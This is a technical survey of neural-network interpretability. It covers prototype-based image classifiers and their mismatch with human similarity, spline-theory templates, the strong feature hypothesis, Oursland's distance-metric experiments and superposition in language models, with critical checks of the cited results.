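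*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent comparison, using ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network, as the baseline. The paper promotes its own design, also named OPAL, but its figures cover many of ProtoPNet's successors too.

| Classifier | Copies of training patches? | Birds | Cats and dogs | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny alone | No | 84.2% | 91.0% | 85.3% |
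| ProtoPNet | Yes | 79.2% | 80.9% | 77.4% |
| ProtoPool | Yes | 85.5% | 80.8% | 71.7% |
| PIP-Net | No | 84.3% | 92.0% | 80.8% |
| OPAL | No | 85.6% | 92.8% | 86.9% |

ProtoPool, which stores patches as prototypes that species can share, matches the best results on birds but does much worse than the plain network on the other two collections. OPAL beats the plain network on all three. It still measures distance, but it has no stored examples. OPAL assigns the classes a fixed set of directions before training, and the network learns to produce activations that point along them. It then picks the class whose fixed vector is nearest, which is the same as picking the highest cosine because all the vectors have length 1.

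### Close in activation space, different to the eye

ProtoPNet's explanations depend on the assumption that patches with similar activations look similar to a person. The arithmetic does not guarantee this. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) stated the assumption as an equivalence, in which two patches have similar activations in ProtoPNet if and only if they look similar to a human. They then tested each direction.

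In one experiment, researchers took correctly classified photographs in which the network had matched, for example, a stored example of a head with the bird's head. They added noise too faint for a person to see, changing no colour value by more than 8 on a scale of 255. The network then matched the stored head with the bird's stomach, more strongly than it had matched it with the real head, and still classified the species correctly. A high similarity score therefore doesn't guarantee that the two parts look alike to a person.

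The other experiment tested whether patches that look alike get similar scores. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species, which left faint blemishes, but not those of the other 100. The trained networks then gave an uncompressed photograph a much lower similarity to the best-matching prototype than they gave its compressed version, although the two look almost the same. The networks had learned to use the blemishes to identify the species, but a user who saw only the matching patches would have thought they were matching feathers.

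The compression result is more worrying in practice because compression could differ between classes by accident if their photographs came from different sources. Someone has to design the noise for the stomach experiment, and ordinary classifiers are vulnerable to such noise too. Neither experiment shows that most matches on ordinary photographs are misleading. Hoffmann and colleagues described their paper as a call for caution and didn't dispute that prototypes are useful. Training on altered images made the networks more robust but less accurate.

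One remedy is to tell the user what a match depends on. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020), which predates Hoffmann's experiments, gives each prototype importance scores for visual characteristics such as hue and shape. A user can then see that a prototype responds mainly to hue, even if its picture suggests a distinctive shape. The scores make this mismatch easier to notice but don't remove it, and they help only with characteristics that somebody thought to measure.

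To bring its matches closer to human judgement, PIP-Net is trained to assign two altered versions of the same image patch to the same prototype, which should make small changes in colour or lighting matter less. But a PIP-Net "prototype" is one of the network's own output channels, so there is no separate vector to compare the patch with. PIP-Net therefore improves the match with human judgement partly by moving back towards an ordinary network.

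Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, tested how stable these matches are. They slightly changed the brightness, contrast and colour of test photographs, added noise, blur and mild compression, and measured how far the matches moved. PIP-Net's matches were more stable than those of the other two designs tested, ProtoPNet and ProtoPool. The researchers deliberately departed from the original training recipes, so their accuracy figures, such as 70.2% for ProtoPNet on birds, are lower than the designs can achieve.

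They also found that about 1,350 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes were active for an average bird photograph. They counted a prototype as active if its similarity score exceeded a tenth of the highest similarity score. This is a loose standard, since a patch at a squared distance of 1 still qualifies when the best match scores 6.5. Even so, an explanation that shows only the five or ten best matches may leave out many small contributions to the vote. Removing the prototypes that seemed to match background lowered accuracy slightly, which suggests that the network had been using some of them.

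High accuracy is not evidence that the templates are sensible either. *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) showed that a newer prototype network could identify birds by comparing them with stored patches of cars. Its accuracy was 85.7%, compared with 87.2% when it used patches of birds. To contribute to the vote, a template only has to lie at a useful place in activation space.

The survey *This looks like what?* (2025) still listed the gap between computed and human similarity as unresolved. It cites a network that gave similarities of 0.960 to 0.993, on a different scale from ProtoPNet's, to pairs that may look different to a person. Two papers from 2026 raise a related problem with which examples a network stores. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) reports that prototypes tend to cluster on the single most informative region unless something keeps them apart. In an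 example from *Diverse by Design* (2026), five of ProtoPNet's prototypes showed background and others repeated the same wing pattern. That paper's own design spreads the prototypes out and reaches 81.6% accuracy on birds.

*Engram Memory Network* (2026) is the most direct recent attempt to measure visible likeness. It reports that its prototypes resemble the input about 17% more closely, on average, than those of the best earlier method. The figure comes from two automatic measures, not from people judging the pictures. These measures usually agree with human judgements, but both are computed from the activations of trained networks, so they could share some of the blind spots they are meant to detect.

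### What an ordinary classifier lacks

One can also describe ordinary classifiers as template matchers. In *Feature Embedding by Template Matching as a ResNet Block*, Görgün, Gürbüz and Alatan (2022) analysed a common building block of ResNets, a widely used family of image classifiers. The block takes the dot product of each small neighbourhood of activations with a set of learned weight vectors. It then outputs a mixture of other learned vectors, dominated by those paired with the best-matching weight vectors. When they replaced the middle of the block with an explicit soft choice of the best match, a small ResNet performed about as well as before.

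That supports reading the block as a kind of matching, but its scores are dot products, which don't peak when the input equals the weight vector, and no projection step ties the weights to a particular training patch. ProtoPNet's prototypes are also learned numbers inside a network, and Chen and colleagues describe them as convolutional filters. The prototypes count as stored templates because the projection makes each one a copy of a recorded patch and the next operation measures the input's distance from that copy.

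## Describing a whole network as a set of templates

ProtoPNet's designers built it to compare images with stored patches. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) argued in *Mad Max* that ordinary networks are template matchers too, although nobody designed them to be. Their result covers most of the designs in use at the time, including convolutional networks and ResNets, and develops a suggestion they had made in *Deep Neural Networks* (2017). The algebra is correct and fairly short, but it is harder to determine whether it explains how a network recognises anything.

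### From two ReLU layers to one dot product

Write the weight vectors of a layer's units as the rows of a matrix W, so that Wx is the list of dot products between the input x and each unit's weights. Take a network with two ReLU layers and a final layer of plain weighted sums, one for each class:

z₁ = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

z₂ = ReLU(W₂z₁ + b₂)

y = W₃z₂ + b₃

For any one input, each ReLU in effect multiplies its total by 1 or by 0. So for that input the first ReLU step amounts to multiplying by a matrix D₁, which has a 1 on its diagonal for each active unit and zeros everywhere else. A matrix D₂ does the same for the second step. Substituting these gives

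y = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

and collecting the terms that contain x gives

y = A[x]x + b[x], with A[x] = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ and b[x] = W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃.

The square brackets show that A and b depend on the input, because D₁ and D₂ do. Each row of A[x] has as many entries as the input, so in an image classifier one can display it as a picture. The score for a class is the dot product of the input with that class's row, plus a constant. Balestriero and Baraniuk call the row a template for the class. More layers only add more factors to the product. Max pooling also fits this form, since keeping the largest of several numbers means multiplying it by 1 and the others by 0. Mathematicians call a function made of flat pieces like this an affine spline, so people often call this description of networks spline theory.

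The smallest example has two ReLU units and no biases:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

For the input (3, 1), only the first unit is active, so the template is (1, −1) and the score is 3 − 1 = 2. For (1, 3), only the second unit is active, so the template is (−1, 1) and the score is again 2. The first template would have given (1, 3) a score of −2. More plainly, this network computes how far apart its two inputs are, which means comparing them with each other, and there is no pattern for them to match.

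Each template here equals one unit's weight vector only because one unit is active at a time. If we add a third unit, ReLU(x₁ + x₂), the input (3, 1) gives 2 + 0 + 4 = 6, and its template is (1, −1) + (1, 1) = (2, 0). For (1, 3) the template is (0, 2). No unit has either of these as its weights. An analyst can work out the template once the input has determined which units are active, but the network computes its output by adding activations and never forms the template.

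### The case for calling them templates

Engineers already use classifiers of this form. A radar receiver can detect the echo of a known pulse by multiplying the incoming signal by a copy of the pulse and adding up the products, a method called a matched filter. If the signal is one of several known patterns plus the simplest kind of random noise, a bank of matched filters with suitable constants is the best possible classifier. The formula above has the same form, with b[x] as the constants. If a network is a bank of matched filters, this result, which is long-established and well understood, explains why the network works.

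The formula also divides the space of possible inputs into regions. Inputs in the same region activate the same units, so they share the same A and b. Balestriero and Baraniuk trained a toy network with two inputs, hidden layers of 45 and 3 units, and four classes. In principle, the 48 hidden units can be on or off in about 281 trillion combinations. After training, they counted 442 regions on average, of which 237 contained any training data.

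Geometry rules out nearly all the other combinations. Each first-layer unit switches on or off at a straight line, and 45 lines can cut a plane into at most 1,036 regions. Some regions contained training points from more than one class. The network could still tell these points apart because the dot products vary within a region, so the scores matter as well as the region.

In one special case, when the bias is −|w|²/2, the boundary of a region does come from comparing the input with a template. This bias, which lets weighted sums pick the nearest template, also makes a single ReLU unit switch on exactly when the input is nearer to w than to the zero vector. Balestriero and Baraniuk prove a general version, in which a unit that chooses among several weighted sums acts like k-means clustering, a standard method that assigns each input to the nearest of several centres. But ordinary training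 doesn't tie a unit's bias to the length of its weight vector, so one can't assume that trained units have this property.

To test how much the templates contribute to classification, the researchers trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on small photographs in ten categories (CIFAR10). They classified test images twice, once with the full score and once with the dot product alone, leaving out b[x]. They also varied whether training used biases and batch normalisation, a step that recentres and rescales activations.

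| Training | Digits, full score | Digits, template alone | Photographs, full score | Photographs, template alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 99.4% | 99.4% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Biases only | 99.4% | 99.4% | 78.5% | 66.5% |
| Batch normalisation only | 67.9% | 67.9% | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| Both | 99.5% | 81.9% | 80.6% | 34.6% |

The first row shows that a network can classify well without biases. Balestriero and Baraniuk took it as confirming the matched-filter interpretation, but any accurate network without biases would give the same result. Such a network has b[x] = 0 for every input, so the dot product is its whole output and the two columns have to agree. The last row is more informative, and it is evidence against the interpretation. The most accurate network on photographs lost more than half its accuracy without b[x], so the match with the template was far from enough to determine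 its answers.

Their other experiment tried to improve the templates. If two classes have similar templates, an input that fits one will tend to fit the other. To reduce this overlap, the researchers added a penalty to training equal to λ times the sum of (wᵢ·wⱼ)² over all pairs of classes, where wᵢ is the final layer's weight vector for class i. The penalty is zero when all these vectors are at right angles to each other. They trained three networks on CIFAR10 and on CIFAR100, which has a hundred categories, and averaged 15 runs for each setting. On CIFAR100, one network's accuracy rose as soon as λ was above 0. On CIFAR10, a smaller network trained with λ = 1 also overfitted less than it did without the penalty. They describe the gains as significant. *From Hard to Soft* (2018) later reported improvements on three datasets from a similar constraint on the weights feeding each nonlinear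 step.

The gain is a practical success for the theory that suggested the penalty, but it is weak evidence about templates. The penalty applies to the final layer's weights, whereas a template is those weights multiplied by everything the earlier layers contribute. Suppose the final weight vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles, and the earlier layers contribute a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). The templates are then those rows, and their dot product is 1, so they are not at right angles. The penalty may have helped for another reason. The researchers suggest that it also gives different classes training updates at right angles to one another.

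### What the formula leaves open

Every network of piecewise linear layers has an A[x] and a b[x], including an untrained network with random weights and the two-unit network that measures how far apart two numbers are. Being able to describe a network this way is therefore no evidence that it works by comparison.

Finding a template stored in a network is different from describing the network as a set of templates. Researchers can replace a stored prototype in ProtoPNet and see which scores change. In an ordinary network, changing one region's template means changing weights that also help make up the templates of many other regions.

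It is also odd for a template to depend on the input, since a radar engineer chooses the pulse before the echo arrives. Balestriero and Baraniuk worked out the best templates for an idealised network that can give every training image its own set, assuming that all the images are scaled to the same length and the total size of the templates is capped. The correct class's template is then a positive multiple of the image itself, and every other class's template is a small negative multiple of it. With ten classes and a cap of 1, the multiples are about 0.95 and −0.11. On digits, a larger network came closer to this pattern than a smaller one.

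In the ideal case, then, the comparison contributes nothing to recognition. Every training image matches its own copy equally well, so the answer depends only on which class gets the positive copy. The network determines that when it determines which units are active, before any comparison with the finished template could take place. This may also explain why some of the templates that the researchers displayed looked like an airplane or a figure 8, since they had computed those templates for an image of an airplane and an image of an 8. Real networks aren't ideal, and inputs in the same region share their templates, so the dot product presumably contributes something to recognition, but the formula alone doesn't show how much.

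More recent work has extended the description to networks that aren't piecewise linear. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) takes a particular text and treats as constants some of the parts of the computation that vary with the input. A single matrix then reproduces the model's output vector, with an error of about one part in a million, in versions of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. The ordinary derivative at the same input does not reproduce that output. So the matrix accounts for the model's output for this text, but one can't rely on it for a slightly different text. Reproducing one output is easy, because for any function and any nonzero input, some matrix turns the input into the output. This matrix is more interesting than most because it comes from the model's own weights. But a description that applies to more kinds of network can show less about any particular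 one.

The same algebra supports a rival interpretation. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that, taken literally, the spline description makes a network a sophisticated curve fitter, and everything the network has learned amounts to the settings of one folded surface over the input space. Fitting a curve doesn't require templates, so the algebra alone can't establish whether a network uses them.

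The regions have been more useful than the templates. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) used the regions to study why some networks resist small input changes designed to mislead them. Many networks have a few "massive" activations, orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The team argues that these push the totals of later units far from zero, so nearby inputs activate the same units and get the same A and b.

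To test this, they set the four largest activations to zero in a small language model trained on Shakespeare. Their count of region boundaries near an input rose from 11.7 to 43.1, and the share of predictions that survived an attack fell from 59% to 2%. Zeroing four random activations changed little. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because random activations are much smaller, and removing the massive ones also cut the model's accuracy from 63% to 26%. Even so, the explanation is testable and doesn't depend on what any template looks like. It also involves activations whose size can't be a degree of match, since massive activations are typically about the same whatever the input.

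### Rules that no variable stands for

A list of features may likewise describe a network well without matching what the network stores. There is plenty of experimental evidence that networks often represent a property as a direction in activation space. The strong feature hypothesis goes much further, claiming that every variable in a network's computation is such a direction and that each direction stands for something a person could understand on its own. If so, a long enough list of features would explain the whole network.

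The main argument against it is that a system can follow a rule without containing anything that stands for the rule. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation, as opposed to the explicit kind found in a formula or a spreadsheet cell. A chess program might store a statement of how knights move, but another part of the program has to apply that statement to the board. If that part works by looking up a further statement, something has to apply that one too. To avoid an endless series, some part must behave correctly without consulting a stored statement. Every system that follows rules therefore has some tacit representation, and researchers have to find out how much.

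In AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a network with a search through possible continuations, the reason for a move can be tacit. Suppose it chooses a move because the positions that follow turn out better, on average, over a long search. An observer could find a number for how good each position is, as well as the final choice, but there need not be any variable for the reason, which is spread over the whole search. Similarly, a network might sort photographs as if it compared them with a typical airplane, although no part of it represents a typical airplane.

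Even where a feature exists, naming it can leave the explanation incomplete. If a direction in a language model is active on Arabic text, that shows where the model represents the text as Arabic, but not how it identifies the language, which might be by detecting letters of the alphabet or by using grammar. With curve detectors, researchers answered this kind of question by tracing the weights back towards the pixels. Other variables might be hard to name at all. A program that repeats a step needs a counter, and a network could have a clean direction for one, but a researcher who looked only at the inputs that activate it might never guess what it was for.

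Modular addition is a worked case in which the word "feature" fits badly. It is addition on a clock face, so that on a 12-hour clock 9 + 5 is 2. Researchers trained a small network to do it and found that the network turns each number into an angle, represented by its sine and cosine. If a and b are the two angles, the answer is the angle a + b, and

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

The ReLU units in the middle therefore seemed to be multiplying. The researchers checked this against every possible input, but didn't know how the units multiplied. One of the researchers later guessed that the units approximate squares, since xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. A further analysis found that the units together approximate an integral instead.

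In a simplified version, each unit has its own angle φ and computes ReLU(cos(a − φ) + cos(b − φ)), which is an ordinary weighted sum of the sines and cosines of a and b, followed by a ReLU. The sum inside the ReLU equals 2 cos((a − b)/2) cos((a + b)/2 − φ). The units' angles are spread evenly around the circle, and the next layer multiplies each activation by cos 2φ and adds up the results. With enough units, this total is proportional to |cos((a − b)/2)| cos(a + b), which has the cosine of the answer as a factor.

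Each unit in the layer supplies one slice of an area, and adding units makes the estimate of that area finer without detecting anything new. For 9 + 5, the most active unit is the one whose angle points to 7 o'clock, halfway between the two numbers. The label "the midpoint is near 7" is accurate for this unit, and the unit's activation falls off as the midpoint moves away. But a list of such labels would leave out that the layer is estimating an area.

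Defenders of features have some good replies. The inputs to this calculation, which are sines and cosines, and its output are all directions in activation space, so the hypothesis fails only for the step in between. The argument from tacit knowledge also doesn't show that any particular concept lacks a variable, and researchers have found many directions that they can alter to change a network's behaviour in the expected way. Defenders could also loosen the definition of a feature until the slices count, but it would then be hard to say what could refute the hypothesis.

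Another reply is that features can be useful without being the network's own variables. Suppose a network distinguishes red eggs, blue eggs, red cubes and blue cubes. One researcher might describe it with two features, colour and shape, and another with four, one for each kind of object. A third could list what the network does with every image. If the network treats all red eggs alike, the four-way description is a sensible way to divide the testing, even if the network computes colour and shape separately.

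The spline description is an extreme version of this approach, with a separate case for every region. That might be practical for a toy network with a few hundred regions, but not for a large one. Sparse autoencoders can approach the same extreme. *SplInterp* (2025) shows that they are also piecewise linear, and that k-means clustering, which labels each input by its nearest centre, is a special case of them. An autoencoder with enough features could give every training example its own feature. Its features would then be a list of stored examples, even if the network it was describing had stored none.

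## Do small activations mean a close match?

In the previous cases, a large activation was mostly treated as a sign of a good match. Alan Oursland, an independent researcher, proposed the opposite in *Interpreting Neural Networks through Mahalanobis Distance* (2024). He argues that networks learn distances to prototypes, so a unit's activation is near zero for the closest match and grows as inputs get further from the prototype. If he is right, naming a unit after the inputs that activate it most means naming it after its worst matches.

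### How a unit can compute a distance

Ordinary distance treats all directions alike. Statisticians often use Mahalanobis distance instead, which measures how unusual a point is for a group by counting in standard deviations. The same gap then counts for more in a direction where the group's members hardly vary. Suppose the group has mean μ, and its variation splits into uncorrelated directions v₁, v₂, …, each a vector of length 1, with standard deviations s₁, s₂, …. The distance of an input x from the group is

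D(x) = √[(v₁·(x − μ)/s₁)² + (v₂·(x − μ)/s₂)² + …]

Each term inside the root is the square of the number of standard deviations between x and the mean along one direction. A single unit can compute one of these numbers, ignoring its sign, because

|v·(x − μ)/s| = |w·x + b|, with w = v/s and b = −v·μ/s.

The right-hand side is an ordinary weighted sum plus a bias, followed by the absolute value (Abs) instead of a ReLU.

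For example, take a group with mean (3, 1) and a standard deviation of 2 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). A unit with weight vector (0.3, 0.4) and bias −1.3 has an activation of 0 at the mean. The input (6, 5) is 5 away from the mean along that direction, or 2.5 standard deviations, and its activation is 2.5. The input (7, −2) is also 5 away from the mean, but its activation is 0 because it differs from the mean only at right angles to that direction. Since a whole line of inputs gives this unit an activation of 0, it takes several units to single out the mean.

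As with the spline templates, this description fits any unit with nonzero weights, trained or not, because one can always choose a group to match the weights. It becomes informative if the line of zeros runs through the middle of a real cluster of training inputs. Oursland predicts this, but he doesn't expect units to learn the cluster's own directions of variation, because many other sets of directions standardise the data equally well.

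ReLU units fit this idea less well. Two of them can together compute an absolute value, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). For a single ReLU unit, Oursland suggests a bias that puts the cutoff just outside the cluster. The activation is then 0 at one edge of the cluster and everywhere beyond it, δ at the mean, and some value 2δ at the opposite edge. Such a unit measures position along a line, and its activation isn't 0 at the prototype.

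Oursland also points out that negating a distance turns it into an ordinary match score, and that the next layer's weights can do this. If a unit computes an input's distance from a typical "3" and feeds the class "3" with a weight of −1, the class's score rises as the input gets closer to the typical "3". We therefore need to know how later layers use a unit to tell whether a high or low activation indicates a match.

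### Shifting, scaling and capping the activations

Oursland tested the idea in *Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics* (2024) on the MNIST digits. He trained networks with one hidden layer, some using ReLU and others Abs, and ran each experiment 20 times. He then altered the hidden units' totals just before the ReLU or Abs and measured accuracy on the training images.

He disturbed distances by shifting each unit's total by a percentage of that unit's range, which changes which inputs get a zero. He also rescaled the total to try to keep the largest activations roughly the same. He disturbed intensity, meaning the size of large activations, by either multiplying all the totals by the same number or capping them at a percentage of the maximum.

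| Change to the hidden layer | Abs network | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 98.33% |
| Multiply by 10 | 99.99% | 98.33% |
| Multiply by 0.1 | 99.98% | 98.10% |
| Multiply by 0.01 | 94.76% | 75.33% |
| Cap at 50% of maximum | 99.60% | 98.14% |
| Cap at 10% of maximum | 71.05% | 87.56% |
| Shift by 2% of range | 98.85% | 98.14% |
| Shift by 10% of range | 81.40% | 96.31% |
| Shift by 25% of range | 23.43% | 81.60% |

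Oursland found that small shifts hurt the networks' performance while large changes of scale did not, and concluded that the networks rely on distances. But a network in which large activations indicate a match would behave the same way. Suppose the right digit scores 3 and another scores 2, ignoring the final layer's biases. Multiplying every hidden activation by 10 makes the scores 30 and 20, so the right digit still scores higher. Adding 1 to every hidden activation adds the sum of each class's weights to its score. If those sums are −1 for the right digit and 2 for the other, the scores become 2 and 4, and the network chooses the wrong digit.

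Oursland suspected that normalising the class scores might hide some effect of scaling, but he thought this could not explain the drop at very small scales. Final layers usually have biases, which would explain the drop. When the hidden activations shrink to a hundredth of their size, the biases stay the same and start to determine the answer.

The caps are more informative, and their results are evidence against his view. A cap at 10% of the maximum leaves activations near zero unchanged, so it should do little harm if the useful information is there. Yet the ReLU network lost nearly 11 percentage points with this cap. Multiplying every activation by 0.1 also brings them all within that limit but keeps their proportions, and the network then lost only 0.2 points. The network evidently used differences among its larger activations. Differences within the top half of the range mattered little,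 perhaps because few activations reach it.

The significance tests in this study are unreliable. One row compares the unaltered ReLU network with the baseline, which should be identical, and gives odds of about 1 in 10¹⁹ that the difference arose by chance. Oursland acknowledged that his results could not rule out the intensity reading, because it has no agreed definition.

### Six small networks

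In his next study, *Neural Networks Learn Distance Metrics* (2025), he built the two readings into the networks. All six designs had 128 hidden units and ten outputs, one per digit, and he trained each design 20 times. He used cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which converts the class scores into probabilities that add up to one (softmax) and penalises the network for giving the correct class a low probability. This loss therefore always rewards a high score for the correct digit.

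Two control networks had ordinary outputs. In ReLU2 and Abs2, a second ReLU or Abs kept the outputs at zero or above, so the correct digit needed the largest output. ReLU2-Neg and Abs2-Neg then negated the result, so the correct digit needed the output closest to zero, just as the closest match has the smallest distance. Oursland left out the final layer's bias in these designs so that the network could not learn the opposite scale and then shift it back.

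| Network | What the correct digit needs | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Highest score | 96.62% | 0.17 |
| Abs | Highest score | 95.87% | 0.22 |
| ReLU2 | Largest non-negative output | 56.31% | 19.31 |
| ReLU2-Neg | Output closest to zero | 96.46% | 0.17 |
| Abs2 | Largest non-negative output | 95.95% | 0.17 |
| Abs2-Neg | Output closest to zero | 92.25% | 2.07 |

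If networks are biased towards distances, both negated versions should do better than the originals. ReLU2-Neg beat ReLU2 by 40 points, but Abs2-Neg did worse than Abs2 and varied more from run to run. Oursland acknowledged that this complicated his hypothesis but still concluded that ReLU networks have a natural bias towards distances.

The failure of ReLU2 has a simpler explanation. Training changes each weight according to the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. For a class score, the gradient is the class's probability, minus 1 if the class is correct. When all ten digits have a probability of 0.1, the correct digit's gradient is −0.9, so training raises its score, and each wrong digit's gradient is 0.1, so training lowers its score. But a final ReLU multiplies the gradient by 0 wherever the total it receives is negative. If the correct digit's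 total is negative, training doesn't directly raise it, no matter how wrong the answer is.

Suppose the ReLU2 output for "3" is inactive on every picture of a 3 but active on some other digits. Training on those digits lowers the output, and no picture raises it. The hidden activations are never negative, so as long as the hidden layer stays the same, weight changes that lower the output's total for one picture can't raise it for another. Eventually the output may be inactive on every picture, which engineers call a dead unit. ReLU2-Neg reverses the directions, so training on the other nine digits raises the output for "3", and this stops only if the output is inactive on all nine.

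Oursland found that 33% of ReLU2's outputs were dead, meaning permanently inactive, and that many others were active on fewer than 5% of inputs. A digit with a dead output can win only through a tie, so the dead outputs alone limit accuracy to roughly 67%. Each one lowers accuracy by about ten points, so differences in how many died could also explain the wide spread between runs. Oursland attributed the inactivity to an imbalance in the data, in which nine pictures out of ten show some other digit. The imbalance does harm when the ReLU blocks the upward push from the tenth picture. Otherwise, that push of 0.9 would balance the nine downward pushes of 0.1.

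Abs2 is the best check on this explanation. Like ReLU2, it has to give the correct digit a large non-negative output, but its absolute value blocks the gradient only at exactly zero. It reached 95.95%, about the same as the ordinary Abs network. So requiring large outputs for a match did not visibly reduce accuracy when the gradient could pass. Replacing ReLU2's final ReLU with a smooth function that stays positive would test this directly, but Oursland's designs did not include one.

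Researchers had already run into this kind of failure while working on a different problem. Some classifiers replace softmax with non-negative outputs that represent the evidence for each class, so that all the outputs can be zero when there is no evidence. Pandey and Yu (2023), in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, proved that such a network learns nothing from a training image for which every output is zero. A version with ReLU outputs reached only about 36% accuracy on the CIFAR-100 photographs, almost 40 points below an ordinary softmax classifier.

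Pandey and Yu replaced the ReLU with an exponential function and added a term that pushes up the evidence for the correct class. A large output still indicated a match. Their loss differed from Oursland's, so their low score doesn't replicate his, but the blocked gradient comes from the ReLU, whichever loss is used. A later paper, *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (Pandey, Choi and Yu, 2025), extends the analysis to a wider family of output functions and reports that learning also slows as outputs approach zero, even when they never reach it.

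Some of the statistics in Oursland's 2025 study do not fit its table. It reports no significant difference between the ReLU and Abs controls, with t = 1.14, where t is the difference between two averages divided by the estimated error of that difference. From the table, t should be

(96.62 − 95.87)/√((0.17² + 0.22²)/20) ≈ 12,

which is a very clear difference. The discussion section also gives ReLU2 an accuracy of 47.20% instead of 56.31%. For ReLU2 against ReLU2-Neg, the paper states a t of 17.33, in size. The discussion's figures give about 18 and the table's about 9, so the tests probably belong to a different set of runs from the table. The same six results also appear twice, once for 5,000 passes through the training data and once for 50,000. The exact figures are therefore doubtful, but ReLU2's collapse and Abs2-Neg's deficit appear in every version.

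### A layer with a stored reference point

Oursland gave a geometric explanation for why Abs2-Neg did badly. The inputs that give an output of zero form a plane in the 128-dimensional space of hidden activations. He argued that when the output is a distance, as in Abs2-Neg, this plane should pass through the ideal centre of the output's own class, but it must also pass through 127 other points, which are bound to be worse. In Abs2, the plane should pass near the centres of the other classes. He counted 9¹²⁸ possible arrangements, because there are nine other digits to choose from in each of 128 dimensions, and he thought this gave the network more flexibility.

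This account is hard to accept as it stands. Any plane contains infinitely many points besides the class centre, but they matter only if pictures of other digits lie near them. A plane fixed at one point can still rotate in many directions. The 9¹²⁸ arrangements are ways of assigning digits to dimensions, and there is no reason to think training selects among them or that many of them classify well.

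The account also makes the hypothesis hard to refute. If small outputs mark the match, the network is measuring distance to the class's centre, and if large outputs do, Oursland says it is measuring distance from an "anti-center", a point that stands for everything the class is not. Abs2's success therefore fits the distance hypothesis too.

His geometry did suggest a new layer, OffsetL2, which does measure distance. For each class i, it learns a reference point μᵢ and a weight vector αᵢ with one entry per hidden unit. It subtracts μᵢ from the hidden activations, multiplies each difference by its weight, and takes the length of the result. Like the networks with built-in prototypes, the layer compares its input with a separate stored template, but the template need not correspond to a particular training image.

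OffsetL2 networks reached between 97.33% and 97.61% accuracy, with standard deviations of at most 0.14, beating all six earlier designs. A distance layer therefore works well on this task, but this doesn't show that ordinary layers compute distances. The new layer also has twice as many learned parameters as the final layer it replaces.

The comparison between plain and negated versions is more informative. With Abs hidden units, the negated network reached 97.56% and the plain one 97.61%. The plain version gives the highest score to the class whose reference point is *farthest* from the input, yet it did about as well, which is hard to reconcile with a preference for small distances. Oursland took the disappearance of the gap as support for his account of Abs2-Neg. But OffsetL2 removes the plane, so the result can't show which property of the plane caused the problem.

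### Later versions of the claim

Oursland's later work emphasizes small activations less. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (Oursland, 2025) states that the two interpretations differ only in the meaning they assign to the same computation. It treats a class score as a negative distance, so the highest score indicates the nearest prototype. In practice, this agrees with the usual view that a high class score means a good match.

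The paper's main result is about training with the loss −log(e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₂) + …), where d₁, d₂, … are distances to the prototypes. The gradient for each distance equals that prototype's share of the sum, so nearer prototypes get stronger updates, as in standard methods for sorting data into overlapping clusters. This identity holds for any numbers, so it can't show that a network's activations are distances.

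Oursland (2026), in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, trained a single layer of 64 ReLU units with this loss and some added terms, again on MNIST. The weight vectors came to look like digits, which he took as evidence of prototypes. A simple classifier given the 64 activations reached 93.4% accuracy, compared with about 92% for one given the raw pixels.

But on average only 17 of the 64 units were active for a given digit. If zero marks the closest match, the other 47 all matched the digit as closely as possible, including many whose weights resembled different digits. The paper itself describes the active units as the ones relevant to the input, as is usual. Oursland had noticed this problem in 2024, writing that it would be illogical for most outputs of a distance-based layer to give their strongest signal at once.

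All of these experiments used MNIST and networks with at most two layers of weights, and nobody else appears to have repeated them. They show that small networks can learn outputs in which a low value means a match, so it isn't safe to assume that a large activation must be the meaningful one. But they give little reason to think that networks tend to work this way. InceptionV1's curve unit 3b:379 doesn't seem to, since the inputs for which it outputs zero, such as blank walls and arcs facing the wrong way, have nothing in common that could serve as a prototype.

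## What the size of an activation says in language models

Oursland's experiments do not overturn the usual interpretation that a larger activation indicates a better match. That interpretation is harder to apply to language models. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers mostly measure activations along directions that combine many units. Some concepts, such as anger in a sentence, come in degrees, but it isn't obvious what a better match would be for a concept like Arabic script, since a word is either written in it or not.

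### Why one unit responds to unrelated things

In a small language model at the AI company Anthropic, one polysemantic unit responded to academic citations, English dialogue, requests sent to web servers, and Korean text. A large activation of this unit makes it likely that the text is one of these four types, but doesn't indicate which. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) discusses two ways training could produce such a unit.

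One is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction. This can work because most features are absent from any given text. Suppose a layer has only two units but represents three features, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If only the second feature is present, with strength 2, the layer's activations are (−1, 1.73). Their dot products with the three directions are −1, 2 and −1. A ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, leaving only the second feature, with strength 2.

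If the first two features are both present with strength 1, the layer's activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Each of these two features appears half as strong as it is. The size of an activation can therefore depend on what else is in the text, even when the researcher has found exactly the right direction.

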